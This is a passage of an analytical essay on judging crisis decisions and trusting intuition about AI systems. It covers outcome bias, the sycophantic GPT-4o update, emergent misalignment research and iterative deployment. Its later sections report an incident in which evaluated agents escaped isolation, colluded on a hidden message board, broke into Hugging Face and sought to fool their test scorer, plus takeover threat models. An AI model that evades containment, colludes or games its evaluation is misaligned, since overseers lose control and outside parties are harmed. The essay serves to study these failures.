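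The length of the deliberation may therefore matter less than how people use the time. McNamara asked his most useful question on the first evening, when he asked what the situation would be after the United States had acted and what it could still do then. A duty team with only an hour could ask the same question without any experience of the crisis, though answering it well may require knowledge the team lacks. If the team has an option like the blockade, which limits the harm and leaves stronger steps available, it can act without first settling who is right about the system. But such an option may not exist. A company that only restricts a system's access might give it time to copy itself elsewhere, just as the blockade gave Soviet crews time to finish the missile sites.

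## Famous correct calls and outcome bias

Kennedy praised his advisers' deliberation two months after it had ended well, and everyone who has retold the story since has also known the ending, which makes the decision hard to judge fairly. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It matters here because people often defend intuition with stories in which somebody trusted a feeling and averted a disaster.

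Hindsight bias is different from outcome bias. As Baron and Hershey explain in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something ended overestimate how likely that ending seemed beforehand. Suppose a doctor chooses an operation that kills 8 percent of patients, and the patient dies. Someone with hindsight bias thinks the danger should have looked greater than 8 percent, while someone with outcome bias accepts that figure but still thinks worse of the doctor's choice because the patient died. A person can make both errors at once.

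### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling people the exact odds. In one case, a doctor decided on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but had an 8 percent risk of death. Students rated the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. The table gives the average difference in four of the experiments.

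| Participants | Decisions they rated | Scale | Extra points for a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Medical | −3 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 41 | Medical | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 40 | Gambles with known odds | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 29 | Medical | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |

The gambles depended on a fair roulette wheel, so participants had no reason to suspect that the decider knew more than they did. They even thought better of a person for refusing a gamble if they learned that it would have lost. In the last experiment in the table, participants also expected the doctor to be more competent in future after a success. Baron and Hershey counted only people who had said that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

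A fifth experiment, with 111 students, is the most relevant to choosing whom to trust in a crisis. Participants imagined that another student was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that student choose again, and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing student had made the better decisions. Both students switched decks after the first card, but a black card from the unknown deck was a reason to switch, while a red card was a reason to stay.

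FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, which found a large effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings differed between endings by 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had made the decision and by 0.77 when the patient had. The difference was still 0.64 among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, though a group that small gives only a rough estimate. The replication used only one case. It also had no comparison group that wasn't told the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

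Outcomes sometimes deserve weight. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decider knew. A long series of outcomes can also reveal the odds. But a single outcome adds almost no evidence about the decision when the judge already knows the odds and what the decider knew.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had orders to pass such warnings to commanders who could approve a counterattack. He correctly decided that this one was a false alarm.

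Petrov later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", but RFE/RL reports that he also had reasons to doubt the warning. He thought it odd that an American attack would consist of just five missiles, he did not fully trust the detection system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, even minutes later. Many retellings leave these reasons out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018) credits his decision to ignore algorithms and follow his instinct, and NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* also mentions only the feeling.

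These reasons vary in strength. Radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation in the first minutes meant little. The small number of missiles was better evidence of a false alarm, though this depended on the Americans attacking in the way Soviet officers expected. The stakes also favoured waiting. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, whereas a mistaken report of an attack might have led its leaders to start a nuclear war. Petrov's decision would therefore have been defensible even if the missiles had been real.

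The two conditions for skilled intuition did not hold. Nobody had seen a nuclear missile attack, so Petrov could not have learned from experience to tell a real one from a false alarm, and he had had little time to learn the new system's faults. His feeling may have been a real sense that something was wrong, but he seems to have made the call mainly by reasoning. His disposition probably helped too. According to a press account held by the National Security Archive, he was certain that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack, so it took some independence not to report one. However, he described his thinking years later, when he knew he had been right, and he may have remembered his reasons as clearer than they were.

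### Vasily Arkhipov, 1962

The evidence about Vasily Arkhipov is much weaker. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov was on board as chief of staff of the submarine's brigade. Forty years later, at a conference in Havana, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*).

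The famous version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. In his account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the Americans were dropping signalling charges on the submerged boat when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that his crew were going to blast them. Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Later retellings turn this consultation into a lone veto by Arkhipov. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that Maslennikov had agreed to fire and that the captain would normally have needed nobody else's agreement, but that Arkhipov happened to be on board.

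Two other veterans of the submarine, the officers Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, place the crucial moment after it had surfaced. Peace News summarizes their accounts as the historian Serhii Plokhy presents them. An American plane flew over, firing tracer bullets and dropping blinding flares. Savitsky thought he was under attack, hurried below and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer with a searchlight got stuck in the conning tower behind him, which kept Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see an American destroyer signalling an apology. Arkhipov called down to Savitsky to stop.

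In the National Security Archive's (2022) slightly different version, the stuck officer blocked Savitsky's own way down, and the order never reached the torpedo crew. The Archive also notes that Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he attacked the press for the story and said nothing about his own part. He said only that it soon became clear the plane was firing past the submarine. Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59* reports that some other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Russia has not declassified its records of the operation.

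Savitsky probably came close to using the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped calm him, since several accounts agree on this. How Arkhipov reached his judgment depends on which account is true. If he persuaded Savitsky underwater, nobody recorded his argument, and his calm disposition may have mattered most. If he read a signal lamp from the bridge, he was using ordinary recognition. Naval signals have fixed meanings and officers practise reading them, so both conditions would have held for that judgment, even though the crisis was unprecedented. His success would also have depended partly on the accident of a searchlight blocking a narrow hatch.

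### Chesley Sullenberger, 2009

On 15 January 2009, geese struck both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it left New York's LaGuardia airport. The plane lost almost all its thrust and never climbed above about 3,060 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River less than four minutes later, and everyone on board survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board tested whether Sullenberger could have reached a runway. NTSB (2025) describes simulator runs in Toulouse in which pilots started just before the loss of thrust and turned immediately towards an airport. They landed in eight of 15 usable runs, including five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13. Unlike Sullenberger, these pilots knew what was about to happen. In one run, the investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for recognizing the problem and choosing what to do, and that attempt failed.

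One run with a delay cannot establish how often a delayed return would have failed. But a plane without engine power steadily loses height, so delay can only have made a return harder. Even without delay, the success rate was 53 percent, which is poor when failure means crashing in a city. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have returned safely, but that is true only of a pilot who needed no time to decide. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival.

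Ditching was also risky. Sullenberger hit the water at a steeper angle than the aircraft's designers had assumed, and so did the pilots in 11 of 12 simulated attempts. He came down near a ferry terminal in daylight, and the first ferry arrived within about four minutes. If he had ditched on an empty stretch of water, people might have died, even though the decision would have been no worse.

Sullenberger's call is the best example of skilled recognition among the three. Height, speed and distance reliably determine whether a plane can reach a runway, and airline pilots judge approaches constantly and soon learn the result. But he had not practised with two dead engines so close to the ground. Airbus had designed its checklist for that failure to be used above 20,000 feet, and the crew had time for only the first of its three parts. So the conditions for skilled recognition held for judging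 the plane's flight path, but less well for the emergency as a whole. He also had to reason about whether missing a runway would be worse than a bad landing on water.

### What one correct call is worth

An organization that chooses someone to make its next crisis decision because of one famous success may be choosing someone who was lucky rather than skilled. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are skilled at a kind of judgment, and that skilled people are right 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. If all 100 make one call, 18 skilled people and 40 others will be right. A correct call therefore raises the chance that a person is skilled from 20 percent to about 31 percent (18 in 58), but she is still more likely to have been lucky.

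A record of correct calls is much stronger evidence of skill than one correct call. The chance that an expert is skilled is 45 percent after two independent correct calls and about 94 percent after seven in a row. Unprecedented crises are too rare to supply such a record. Experts can build one on familiar incidents, but it would measure a different skill.

If every correct call has the same chance of becoming famous and wrong calls never do, the chance that someone famous for a correct call is skilled is still 31 percent, or 18 in 58. The existence of famous successes is even weaker evidence that anyone has the skill. If none of the 100 candidates had it, about 50 would still be right, giving journalists plenty of successes to write about. Selection is stronger in nuclear crises, because a sufficiently bad call might leave nobody alive to report it.

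Outcome bias can also affect how researchers choose experts to study. Kahneman and Klein say that field studies usually identify experts by a history of successful outcomes, most often as judged by their peers. If those peers are subject to outcome bias, they may recommend some people who were merely lucky.

Defenders of these stories can reply that they were meant to show what good judgment can look like, not to serve as statistics. They are right that we can assess Petrov's argument about five missiles without knowing how the night ended, which is why the reasons are worth preserving. But the same habit can succeed in one case and fail in another. Petrov discounted an alarming signal because he distrusted the system that produced it. The crew at Three Mile Island discounted the hot pipe for a similar reason, and they were wrong. A collection of successes would include Petrov's decision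 but leave out the crew's, making it seem wiser to distrust instruments than it is.

### Reviewing a crisis call

Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing a decision that turned out badly from the decider's viewpoint at the time. They warn that knowing about outcome bias does not remove it. Reviewers who don't know the outcome should therefore judge the decision, using a record made during the crisis. Someone on the duty team should write down what the team knows, what it suspects, which options it has and why it chose one, noting the time of each entry. This record also matters because people may misremember or misrepresent what they knew, especially after a failure.

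The reviewers should allow for the time the team needed to understand the situation, as the investigators did with their 35 seconds. They should also ask how the decision-maker reached her answer. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) gives its staff similar advice. It suggests trying different scenarios on people who rely on general rules, to check that they are not using a rule only because it worked in another situation.

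Suppose the duty team shuts down a system that has a one in seven chance of being dangerous, because the possible harm is bad enough to justify the disruption. The decision is right, but six times out of seven the system will turn out to be harmless and customers will be angry about losing a day's work. If managers punish the team for that result, the next team will learn to wait. Once reviewers have judged the decision, they can learn the outcome and use it to correct the team's estimates of how such systems behave, without changing their verdict.

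They should review successes as closely as failures. If a team lets a dangerous system run and escapes harm by luck, nobody will complain about the bad decision, and the team may well make it again.

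## Whether working with language models builds sound intuition about them

A duty team may have only a few serious incidents to review in a year, but its members probably use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, every working day. If this use gives them skilled intuition about how models behave, they might recognize a good deal of what happens even in an unprecedented crisis.

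Kahneman and Klein's two conditions hold fairly well for single replies. Models have recognizable habits of style and make recognizable mistakes, and someone who asks for a short program can test it a minute later. Experts' judgments of single replies also seem consistent enough to automate. Goldfarb and colleagues built an automated judge of news answers that scored 0.86 on neutrality against the experts' consensus, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

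Feedback is much poorer on rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one reply out of 10,000, and a tester reads 100 replies a day for the 50 working days before the next version arrives. She has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing the behaviour. If she does see it, she will probably see it only once, which gives her little practice in recognising it. When a model works alone for hours, she usually sees the finished product and few of the steps. She learns what it does when nobody is watching only if someone later examines the records.

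The models also keep changing. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Much of what a tester learns about one version still applies to the next, but she can't know in advance which parts will.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of those updates provides the best evidence that familiarity helps. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the leading candidate, called HH internally, was among the top scorers on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing how they responded. Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

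HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off to them. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to seek approval at the expense of everything else. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss it.

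OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the warning more vaguely. It says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but did not record it in the formal test results. Either way, people who knew the model well noticed a change that the measurements had not detected.

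OpenAI overruled the testers because the test results were good and the users who tried HH liked it. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have supported the testers' feeling. It finished releasing HH on 25 April, and users immediately complained about absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Within two days, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it later called the launch "the wrong call".

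The favourable measurements were less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and thinks this helped make the model sycophantic, because people tend to reward agreement. It then evaluated the model partly with an A/B test of whether users liked it. The test results could therefore be biased towards agreement in the same way as the ratings.

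OpenAI changed its procedure afterwards. It said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a qualitative judgment and the metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

These changes are sensible, but the case is weaker evidence for intuition than it first seems. One correct call proves little unless we know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI does not say. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that strange models are common during development and that testers can convince themselves a model is good or bad. A manager who blocked every version that felt slightly off might release very little.

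The testers' feeling also had limits. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released in late March, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no similar objection to GG. Perhaps nobody asked, or perhaps the team had got used to GG and noticed only that HH was worse. Testers who notice only changes will miss a fault they have come to regard as normal.

People also could not tell from the model's tone how much harm its flattery could do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Some of these people had talked to it for hours a day. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so its staff had no feedback on what long conversations were doing to vulnerable users.

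### Researchers asked to predict a strange result

Predicting how further training will change a model is harder than noticing a change in replies you can read, which is what the testers had to do. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without warning the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

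Before publishing, they tested whether other researchers would have expected it. They mixed their real results into a long list of plausible experiments and outcomes and asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising each one was. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's summary that those surveyed found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by researchers who later studied the effect, calls this an alarming gap in the understanding of alignment.

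The design kept respondents from claiming afterwards that they had known all along, as many people did on social media after the paper came out. But Evans described it to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey", and a surprise rating is a loose measure of foresight. A detail as specific as praise for Hitler would surprise almost anyone, even someone who expected training on bad code to cause some wider damage. One commentator was surprised even though he had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. So the survey is good evidence that researchers did not foresee this result, but weaker evidence about their intuitions in general.

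Betley's team made the discovery partly because a result struck them as odd. They had trained the models for another project, on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate. The researchers' experience with models seems to have helped them see that something needed checking, though it didn't let them predict what they would find.

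Later experiments show how hard it would be to learn about this behaviour by watching for it. Evans and colleagues trained a model on ordinary recipes, except that recipes with fish or seafood contained a harmful ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when someone asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when someone asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A person could use that model for months without mentioning the sea and have good reason to think it harmless.

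A developer who tries to repair such a model may only make the problem harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The second round greatly reduced bad answers to the standard test questions, but the models still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding examples.

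People who work with models professionally may already have missed something similar. Evans told 80,000 Hours about models that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used internally to test what its systems could do without safeguards. These models were supposed to help with any request and have no bad aims. They turned out to be somewhat misaligned, and according to Evans, the staff using them had not realized it. This is one researcher's summary of another organization's experience, but it is the most direct evidence here on whether daily use is enough, and it suggests that in this case it was not.

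Experience with one model may also mislead people about the next. The original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family, yet *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found none in another Qwen model of similar size. Its own experiments reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points, but seldom in openly available models. Models that initially behaved better also got worse by more, with a correlation of −0.60. This may be partly because they had more room to get worse, but a tester could easily have assumed that a well-behaved model would be harder to corrupt.

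Researchers who specialize in the effect have had to correct their own first impressions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this apparent realignment came from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Someone who saw only the first experiments would have learned the wrong lesson from quick, seemingly clear feedback.

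### Predicting a model from its replies

Two studies from 2026 tested how well people predict a model's behavior in more ordinary use. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked 246 members of the public to read a chatbot's instructions and predict six of its traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Participants then talked to the chatbot for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Everyone did this once without help. In a second session, 81 people again had no help, 85 saw a chart of the model's traits based on its internal activity at the start, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message.

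The people with charts judged the model more accurately and were less overconfident, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. Both improvements were modest, about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers marked the participants against the same internal scores that the charts displayed, so part of the improvement may only reflect their ability to read a chart. The participants were also ordinary users of a small model. The study suggests that replies leave out information about a model's state, but it can't show how much an experienced tester would miss.

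Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a stricter standard by checking people's predictions against the model's actual answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a variation. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted better when they also read the model's explanation of its first answer, although earlier research found that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. When two other AI systems made the predictions, the weaker one gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15, so an explanation's value depends partly on how well the reader could already predict the model.

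Both studies cover short exchanges, where a user's experience is most relevant. Even in these, people's sense of which tasks are hard can mislead them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the mathematics and programming problems a model finds difficult differ systematically from those people judge difficult. Simple formulas could predict from a model's internal activity, before it wrote anything, whether it would succeed. A tester who sees a model solve a very hard problem may trust it with one that seems easier, but she learned that rule from experience with people, and it may not hold for models.

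### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers who use AI tools can misjudge whether the tools save them time. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster (Dubach, 2026).

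The likely reason is that they lacked the right feedback. A developer who finishes a task with AI finds out how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. She has to guess, and she may count the typing she was spared more readily than the time she spent correcting the result.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and got different results.

| Developers | When | Estimated effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
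|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks AI likely saved more time by early 2026 than the experiment measured.

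These revisions make the 2025 result a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now, but they do not show that the developers' intuition was sound. A developer who believed throughout that AI made her 20 percent faster would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and might have been about right a year later. Her belief would have become more accurate because the tools improved, without her learning anything about her own judgment.

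People's estimates have since risen. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made them three times as fast at the median and had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. They expected the gain in value to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between belief and measurement. That would suggest people can learn to discount their own sense of how much AI helps, though METR's work may just benefit less from AI.

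### What Ajeya Cotra had wrong

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra underestimated what a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra helped investigate the incident, and in August she listed what she had believed before she began.

- **Scale.** She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had started several others. The investigators found about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, of which about 700 worked together on the attack.
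- **Coordination.** She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other and suspected a garbled account of something routine. The investigators found a message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.
- **Aims.** She had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. They had already found a way to work out the answers, and most of those that attacked wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

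Cotra began with little information, so these errors don't all come from bad intuition. But each of her first guesses resembled something familiar. She pointed out that the typical cheating researchers had documented six months earlier involved single agents altering a test or looking up its answers. Her knowledge of those cases was accurate, but it suggested a smaller and simpler explanation than the true one. One person's list can't show how common such errors are, and few specialists publish lists of their own errors.

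### Which intuitions have earned trust

An experienced tester's feeling that a model's replies have changed deserves the most trust. She has seen thousands of normal replies and can read the new ones directly, and the GPT-4o case shows that testers can notice problems that measurements miss. Her colleagues should treat that feeling as a reason to delay a launch or look more closely, even if she can't name the fault. Specialists' judgments of single answers in their own field also deserve considerable trust, as long as they can check some of those answers against the facts.

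There is much less reason to trust the opposite feeling, that a model is fine. Months of good behaviour are evidence about the situations in which people saw it, but provide little evidence about rare prompts, long unsupervised work or the effects of further training. Intuitions about how much AI helps, or how fast it is improving, have a poor record too, because daily use seldom provides the comparison that would correct them.

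Testers could improve on this by writing down what they expect of each new version before they try it, then counting how often they were right. Goldfarb and colleagues note that in Philip Tetlock's later work, forecasters who used structured methods and checked their accuracy regularly did much better than experts who relied on unstructured judgment. This record would also show which predictions still hold when the model changes.

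In the hypothetical case, the senior member is certain that the system is harmless because she has watched it repair software for months. In that time, she saw nothing like the transfer of files to an unknown server.

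## Whether weaker AI systems prepare people for a crisis

The senior member's confidence came from watching one system do one kind of work. AI developers hope to gain broader experience from a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last. OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment". It releases a system, learns from the problems that follow and releases a stronger one, while the rest of society learns too. If this works, people who face an AI crisis will already have handled smaller versions of it, so their intuition may deserve more trust.

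### The argument for learning in steps

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans, argues for deploying weaker versions first so that society seldom has only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI said most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without real experience was very difficult. It argued that a gradual transition would let people learn while the stakes were still fairly low.

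The argument that weaker AI systems prepare people for a crisis assumes that AI progress is continuous, as OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025. If AI were instead going to become powerful in one sudden jump, people could only practise for that moment and treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it took that approach in 2019, when it at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. But it admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

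Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 in a document. He also thought the document made OpenAI inclined to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). Such evidence rarely exists before a new kind of failure.

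An early failure prepares people for a later one only if it resembles the later failure, somebody notices it, they interpret it correctly, and the people who make the decisions hear about it. Suppose each of these conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met, independently of the others. One early failure then has a 41 percent chance of helping. With three early failures, the chance that at least one helps rises to about 71 percent, assuming that either all three resemble the later failure or none do. Under that assumption, no number of early failures can raise the chance above 80 percent, because there is a 20 percent chance that none of them resembles the later one. The 80 percent figure for each condition is invented, and the calculation probably overstates the benefit of repeated failures, since an organization that misreads one warning may misread the next for the same reason.

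*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which learning from a limited deployment seems to have worked. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was told to share some results only inside the company, but it got round its restrictions and posted them publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI paused access, turned this and similar failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, and then restored limited access. It saw no serious problem in the following weeks and concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. OpenAI published the paper on 20 July 2026, the day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

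### A decisive case of a different kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the most important case, superintelligence, will not resemble the earlier ones. A superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that it could kill everyone if it preferred to. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone. A weak AI doesn't see taking over as a realistic option, but a superintelligence would, so the tests leave out the situation that matters.

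Testing weaker AI systems to predict how a more powerful one will behave has been compared to making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. He knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour proves little. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had real power, but the AI they are worried about is one they couldn't fool. Any lesson from weaker systems therefore depends on a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody can fully test that theory in advance.

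*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the danger with the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a valve that leaked slowly during the 11-month flight, which made the engine explode when it restarted. Engineers could not bring the probe back to repair it. But they survived the failure and could build other probes, which Yudkowsky and Soares think would not be true after a failure with superintelligence.

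In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. A contributor quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that humans would not have to control a superintelligence unaided, because they would first control something slightly weaker than AGI, then use its help to control AGI, and so on. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* includes the objection that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single point of no return. One reply there is that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between failures people can study and failures that kill them.

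Three Mile Island provides evidence for both sides. The pressure there fell gradually, yet the operators' experience became misleading. But Dunn had already learned the right lesson from the milder incident at Davis-Besse. People can prepare for a qualitative change if they first encounter it in a case they can survive. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any survivable case would be close enough to the real crisis, and the failures people have survived can't settle whether they are right.

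Change may also be sudden. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the newsletter writer thezvi rejects OpenAI's assumption that AI progress will have no sudden changes of kind. A commenter quoted in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* recalls Christiano giving only a 40 percent chance to a slow transition, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that even a leading defender of gradual change is unsure of it.

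### The warnings at OpenAI

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the other three requirements. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got round the controls meant to isolate them, cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's staff had been seeing smaller versions of this for weeks, although Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson calling it "an unprecedented incident". The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

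| Date in 2026 | What staff saw and did | What they did not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | How far this behaviour would spread |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents had gained administrator access to a shared server the day before |
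| 4 to 6 July | The server failed; responders found the break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it | The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see why it mattered |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests | Agents would reach the internet again within about a day |
| 17 July | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | OpenAI's agents were the intruders |
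| 19 July | A new alert led responders to begin stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later | The alert had anything to do with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, made the connection and told Hugging Face | The full extent of the damage |

The model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so this was not strictly iterative deployment. The incident is still a test of whether people learn from small failures in time for larger ones. The early failures very closely resembled the later one, since agents had already been communicating and reaching the internet without permission in May. People noticed these failures but did not learn from them, because staff misinterpreted the signs and did not pass them on to the right people.

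Experience with released products would have been a worse guide. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Someone who knew these models only from ChatGPT would have had little reason to expect what they did in the tests.

### A familiar break-in and an unfamiliar intruder

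Much of the response was good security work. On 5 July responders took the compromised server offline, kept its contents as evidence and cancelled the agents' passwords. By the next day they had closed the known weaknesses and told the company that makes the server software. These steps might have been enough against a human thief using a stolen password.

A security team would not normally let a thief back into the building two days after a break-in, but OpenAI gave similar agents another chance when it restarted the tests. Some of them ran on a model that had been in training while the unauthorized message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of this kind of behaviour. Rebuilding a server could not undo that training or change the tasks, so the agents still had the same reason to look for a way out. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198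 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

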